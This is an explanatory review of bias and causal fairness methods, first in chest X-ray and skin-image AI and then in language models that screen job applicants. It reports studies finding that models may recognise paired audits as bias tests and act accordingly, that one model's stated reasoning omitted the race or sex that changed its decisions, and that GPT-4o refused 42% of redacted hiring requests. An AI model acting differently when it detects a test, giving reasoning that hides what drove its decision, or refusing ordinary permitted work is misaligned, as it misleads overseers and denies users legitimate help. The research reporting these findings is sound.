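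Some of the apparent signs of race or age in an image may come from the equipment. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take an X-ray affect how networks recognise race, and that correcting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias.

One such setting is the direction of the beam. The beam normally passes through a standing patient from back to front, but often has to pass from front to back when the patient is too ill to stand. In an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that the odds of an image being labelled with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were more than three times as high for front-to-back images. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association. A network could therefore learn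 to treat the beam's direction as a sign of disease. If staff took front-to-back images of one racial group more often, such a network would wrongly flag more of that group's healthy patients, even if it could not recognise race.

Equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still recognised race when all the training images came from one type of machine or one hospital. But Sharma did not match pairs on scanner or hospital, so the apparent reliance on age and sex could partly be reliance on how staff took the images.

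### Fairness at a second hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a network to avoid demographic shortcuts still helps when other hospitals use the network. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including group DRO and two methods that remove group information from a network's features. They measured fairness as the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease.

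On new images from the same collection, the alternatives worked well. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and one of the removal methods could close that gap while keeping AUROC similar. Fairer networks tended to have larger calibration gaps when recognising healthy X-rays, as the conflict between equalised odds and calibration would suggest.

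The team then tested the networks on five other image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak, but for effusion and age the correlation was 0.98.

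A network can become unfair at a new hospital because its error rate rises more for one group than for another. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford was almost equally likely to misclassify sick men and sick women as healthy. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network without seeing the new hospital's data. Among networks with adequate accuracy, choosing the one whose features revealed the least about demographics led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Both Yang's and Brown's teams found that, among networks trained for the same task on the same data, those encoding more demographic information were often less fair. Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding is a poor guide to fairness came from comparing networks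 trained on different datasets.

### When several things change at once

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use causal graphs to explain why fairness often fails to transfer. They add a variable $S$ for the hospital, with an arrow to everything that differs between hospitals for reasons the rest of the graph does not explain. A classifier that takes only the image $X$ is certain to keep the same equalised-odds gap if

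$$X\perp S\mid Y,A$$

For their result, Asiaee and Aryan assume that people of the same group with the same outcome look alike in both places. Different cameras could violate this assumption.

The team checked for each arrow in turn. For example, to see whether disease rates differed for reasons other than age and sex, they weighted the patients so that both places had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was.

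They applied this to a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an American remote dermatology service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on the American data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data. The tests showed that all three parts of the graph had changed. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions occurred at different rates among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even after accounting for age, sex and diagnosis. In one group of older women with the same diagnosis, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

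In a second case, the team used hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained a model on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit, but the model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in general units and relatively accurate for that age group in cardiac units.

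The team tried to fix this model by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points, and the equalised-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.16. The reason for admission, which the model did not have, probably affects patients' ages, previous illnesses, treatments and length of stay. A method that kept only inputs with the required stability would have had no inputs left.

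### Why removal cannot help on matching data

These studies mostly compare fairness gaps, which can shrink because a model gets worse for everyone. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove that removing group information cannot improve accuracy when the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

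Their argument divides an image into features $X_Z$ that the disease causes and features $X_A$ that the protected attribute causes. They call a dataset unbiased if $X_A$ adds nothing to the prediction once $X_Z$ is known:

$$Y\perp X_A\mid X_Z$$

If the training data are unbiased, nothing in training leads a well-trained ordinary network to encode $X_A$, so there is nothing to remove. If the test data are biased, removing $X_A$ loses information that would have improved predictions. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the training data are biased and the test data are not, which is impossible when the two have the same distribution.

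Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of older and younger patients. A disease affects 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones, and a shadow appears on the scans of 60% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. Among patients with the shadow, 56% of the older ones are sick but only 25% of the younger ones. The most accurate rule diagnoses only older patients with the shadow, and it is right 82% of the time. If age is ignored, patients with the shadow have a 43% chance of being sick, so the most accurate rule diagnoses nobody and is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, where 20% of both age groups have the disease, the rule that uses age is right 78% of the time and the rule that ignores it is right 80% of the time. Removing age helps there only because age and disease are no longer linked.

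Jones and colleagues then tested which kinds of bias the removal can correct in practice. They used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They created each bias by altering the training data for one group, then tested the networks on unaltered images. The experiments took 660 training runs, including those without added bias.

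| Bias in the training data | What the researchers altered | Effect of removing group information, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Disease looks different in one group | Images | Sometimes improved accuracy for that group |
| Disease rates differ between groups | Which patients to include | Little or no benefit |
| One group's labels contain more errors | Labels | Little or no benefit |

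The gains were at most a few percentage points, and they occurred only when a network could easily tell the groups apart. When the groups were hard to distinguish, removal reduced accuracy for both groups, by tens of points in the worst cases. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network must then discard signs of disease along with the faint signs of group. This may explain why full independence reduced accuracy so little in Parikh and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, where group was easy to recognise.

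Different disease rates in the two age groups probably cause the same problem here as they did for the parity penalty. In the first hospital's data, the shadow appears on 32% of older patients' scans and 24% of younger patients' scans, so making features independent of age discourages the network from using the shadow.

The lack of benefit with biased labels is more surprising, since Jones and Glocker found that such labels do less harm when a network cannot easily tell the groups apart. Perhaps too much group information remained, or the loss of disease information outweighed the benefit.

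The results may also differ for real biases. Jones and colleagues treated the original datasets as unbiased, which they probably are not, and acknowledge that artificial changes are unlikely to reproduce the full complexity of biases in real data.

### What a hospital needs to know about its data

Before choosing between these methods, a hospital needs to know whether the patients the network will diagnose resemble those in its training data. If they do, removing group information cannot make diagnoses more accurate, although the hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy to equalise error rates. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Yang's colleague Haoran Zhang recommends that hospitals train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

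If the training data come from elsewhere, the hospital needs to know why group and disease are linked in them. When the link comes from how the dataset was assembled, as with PAPILA's younger volunteers, balancing the ages is a sensible first step, and it worked for Brown and colleagues' effusion networks. When the link comes from missed diagnoses, the hospital needs better labels, because neither balancing nor removal will recover those diagnoses. If one group's disease looks different because its patients reach hospital later, removal might help, but so might collecting more scans of early disease in that group. If the disease really is more common in one group, the hospital may want the network to use that fact.

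The hospital usually cannot distinguish these explanations using the images alone. It also needs records of how it recruited patients, who made each diagnosis and by what standard, and which scanner and view staff used. It needs patients' demographics too, both to measure how easily a network can tell demographic groups apart and to match sick patients with healthy ones.

Finally, it needs enough local cases with reliable diagnoses to check the result. Suppose a network misses 20% of sick patients in each of two groups. With 50 sick patients per group, the estimated difference in miss rates could easily be off by 16 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 500 sick patients per group, which a small hospital may not see in a year.

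## Language models that screen applicants

An employer that screens job applicants with a language model can submit one résumé twice under different names and compare the decisions. Researchers call this a paired-résumé test. It approximates changing the applicant's race, whereas a hospital cannot X-ray the same patient as a member of another race.

### Changing only the name

Write $D(n,r)$ for the model's decision on a résumé with name $n$ and other contents $r$, where 1 means an interview and 0 a rejection. If $w_i$ is a name common among White Americans and $b_i$ one common among Black Americans, the test estimates

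$$\Delta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[D(w_i,r_i)-D(b_i,r_i)\big]$$

over $m$ résumés. This is an intervention on the name alone, which avoids the dispute over whether anyone can switch a person's race. But names can signal more than race, including class and citizenship.

A name-swap test measures the model's direct response to the name. It cannot detect differences that reach the decision through schools, past jobs or wording, because these are the same in both versions of the application. Suppose a model adds 4 points for a woman's name and 2 points for each year of experience, and the women who apply have two years less experience on average than the men. The test finds a 4-point advantage for women, although men and women have the same average score. A model that ignored names but marked down graduates of historically Black colleges would pass the test.

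### Who the models favour

The best evidence from real hiring concerns human employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 points when comparing applications for the same type of job at the same employer.

Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted this design to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They took 6,006 real job adverts and invented four pairs of candidates for each advert, which made 24,024 Black-White pairs per model. The two candidates in each pair were identical except for their names. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

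| Model | Released | Group favoured | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White | 2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black | 3.01 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black | 0.61 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | Neither | 0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Neither | 0.14 points (not significant) |

Of the 13 models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, nine favoured Black candidates and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. Gender showed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and ten of the 12 newer models tested favouring women by up to 5.80 points.

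Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later rounds of training, which shape how a model answers, caused the reversal. That is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, so the trend depends on a single model. Among the newer models, release date explains little. The two Llama models came out four months apart, and their gaps differ by nearly 3 points.

An average gap also hides individual decisions that offset each other. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest preference for Black candidates, treated two candidates with the same record differently in 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total. The published gap implies that it advanced only the Black candidate in about 2,183 of these pairs and only the White candidate in about 1,460.

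The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. These models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered her less money.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pay gap in a larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They filled in each of 2,484 anonymised résumés 12 times, once for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between ethnic groups varied by model.

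These versions differed in wording as well as name. A male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager", so the team varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the estimate when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
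|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

A test that changed only the name, title and pronouns would have found about a third of the gap in Llama and Mistral, and no significant gap in GPT-4o-mini. But the wording came from deliberately stereotyped phrases written by a language model, so these figures do not measure how much wording contributes to pay gaps between real applicants. When they played a senior expert with fairness training, the wording still raised the estimate in all four models, but the name had a significant effect only in Llama.

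All of these audits are simulations, even when they use real adverts or résumés. No employer acted on the answers, and nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well, so the researchers cannot test equalised odds or calibration. Litigation may eventually provide evidence from real hiring. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Those claims are still allegations, and the race and sex bias they describe is the opposite of the gaps found in most of the newer models.

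### How the audit changes the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no gaps by race or sex when they used simple hiring prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

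Other details can have the opposite effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models by varying the job advert instead of the candidate. Adverts with words such as "competitive" lowered scores for women, and adverts that stressed "seamless cultural fit" lowered scores for non-White candidates. The prompts stated each candidate's race or sex, which real applications seldom do. The adverts in the gender test also had different job titles, so the wording was not the only difference between them.

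In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

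The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the candidates' demographics. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so it is safer to conclude that they are similar in size.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models always ranked applications as equal when only the names differed. The models did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so this result does not prove that they were hiding a racial preference. But when asked later what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. An obvious paired test may therefore show how a model behaves when it can recognise a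 test.

Forbidding ties creates a different problem because it can produce the appearance of bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that across 41,717 paired comparisons, the usual forced choice produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 because of format and position, not real bias. At that ratio, one group's selection rate is 39% of the other's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of adverse impact, so an employer could fail that check because of how the auditor laid out the question.

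### Blinding the model

The simplest way to impose causal structure on a screener is to delete the name, which removes its direct effect on the decision. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that a woman's name raised scores by 0.139 points and that redaction reduced this effect by 0.135. This was almost guaranteed because the redacted prompts for men and women were identical. One model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

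Another option is to leave the information in and tell the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared this with removing the information. They wrote 65 yes-or-no cases, such as a loan or a promotion, each in eight versions covering two genders and four racial groups, plus a blind version that left out race and gender. They measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes" against "no" and recorded its distance from the model's answer to the blind version.

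| Instruction | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although the gaps between groups mostly shrank. Both can happen if an instruction shifts everyone's answers. Suppose the blind answer is 0, and the model gives men 1 and women 2. If an instruction changes these to 4.0 and 4.2, the gender gap falls from 1 to 0.2, but the average distance from the blind answer rises from 1.5 to 4.1.

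These distances do not show how many decisions changed. A fall in log-odds from 10 to 6.15 is as large as GPT-4.1's average distance without any instruction, but it lowers the probability of "yes" only from 99.995% to 99.8%.

Christian and Mazor then let each model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The copy never sees the person's race or gender, so neither can affect its answer. When the researchers wrote the redactions and supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blind answers than they were under any instruction alone, and showed no significant bias for or against any group.

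The models were less reliable when they had to do the redacting themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and 33% of the prompts it redacted still contained gendered pronouns. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 78%. An employer would do better to have separate software redact the application and send only the result to the model.

Neither kind of blinding deals with proxies. Removing race and gender made each of Christian and Mazor's cases identical across groups, but real résumés contain other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, built 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for a Singapore setting, covering four ethnic groups and two genders. The languages listed were enough for models to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Tan and colleagues conclude that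 such markers can materially affect hiring decisions. Redacting languages as well would remove a real qualification for some jobs.

### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the model's use of race and sex wherever the information comes from. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers at every layer of its network. The researchers computed a "race direction" $u$ of length 1 from prompts about White people and prompts about Black people, much as Sharma computed directions for age and sex in medical images. They found a gender direction in the same way. As the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each list $v$ with

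$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If those averages are 3 and 1, every candidate ends up at 2, whether the original value was 3.4 or 0.7. The program makes this change for both directions, at every layer and every position in the text.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can use the method only with access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial services generally do not provide.

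The edit also worked against one proxy for race, college affiliation. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a particular college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this gap, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from separate prompts that did not mention these colleges. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and then used it. But the test covers only four colleges and does not show whether the edit would work as well on languages, hobbies or gendered wording.

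Removing a direction can also erase too much information or too little, as Sharma found with age in retinal images. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that insufficient erasure can give a false sense of protection, and that a protected attribute can be entangled with content the task needs. Equal interview rates do not show that enough was removed, because *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions a model encodes. In its hiring task, moving a model's internal numbers along a direction for "expertise" changed hiring rates, so race could also affect decisions through the model's estimate of competence.

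### Generating text from a causal graph

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) control the facts a language model writes about instead of editing the model. Their system produces fictional profiles and does not screen applicants. To get a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary, an analyst supplies a causal graph and survey data on the relevant population, then chooses which effects of sex to remove. For example, the analyst might remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but allow effects that pass through education.

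The system adjusts the survey data to match those choices, roughly by preserving each person's rank. If a woman's salary is at the 60th percentile for women with her education and job, her adjusted salary is at the 60th percentile for comparable men. The system then draws a profile from the adjusted data and instructs the language model to write a story with exactly those facts.

Okanović and colleagues tested this with four language models, using three US surveys and one artificial population. When they removed all effects of race or sex, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education, a larger salary gap remained, as intended.

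The method also deals with proxies among the variables in the graph. Let $X$ be sex, $Z$ background variables such as age, and $Y$ the generated facts. If the graph is correct and the analyst removes every effect of sex on $Y$, the adjusted distribution $P^*$ satisfies

$$P^*(X\mid Z,Y)=P(X\mid Z)$$

Once age is known, education and salary then give no further information about sex. This guarantee does not cover the rest of the prose, so stories could have the right salaries and still call women "understanding" and men "technical". Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may remain.

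An employer could use this idea by having a language model extract qualifications from each résumé and a separate, causally constrained model score them. The employer would need to test the extraction step on its own, because a language model might describe the same experience differently when the applicant's name changes. It would also need a credible causal graph and data representative of its applicants.

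### Auditing the paths on realistic résumés

Paired-résumé tests give men and women the same qualifications, but in real applicant pools their qualifications may differ. *PopResume* contains 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, built from US survey data to preserve realistic links between demographics, education, experience and state of residence. It uses language models to score each résumé from 0 to 100, then divides the effect of race or sex on the score into path-specific effects: one through education and experience, one through name and address, and a direct effect for whatever remains. A paired-résumé test would mainly measure the effect through name and address.

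They ran 120 evaluations, combining the five occupations with different models, résumé formats and protected attributes. The counts below cover effects in either direction.

| Finding | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state race or sex | 49 of 80 |
| Effects through both qualifications and name or address | 53 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
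| Effect through name or address only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |

In the last row, comparing average scores would have suggested that the model treated the groups alike. In the third row, a paired-résumé test would have found nothing, and an employer might defend the gap by attributing it to legitimate qualifications. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

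The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. A program wrote each résumé from the listed variables alone, so when a résumé does not state the candidate's race or sex, any real response to them should have to pass through the name, address, age, education or experience, most likely the name. To estimate the effects, the researchers merged the categories of variables with many values. If these included names, some of what the models inferred from individual names was probably counted as a direct effect. The division between direct and proxy effects is therefore uncertain.

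*PopResume* also includes only a few proxies. Addresses identify a state but not a neighbourhood, the schools are fictional, and names depend only on sex, age and race. A model that shows no measured proxy effect on these résumés could still respond to the languages, hobbies and colleges on real ones.
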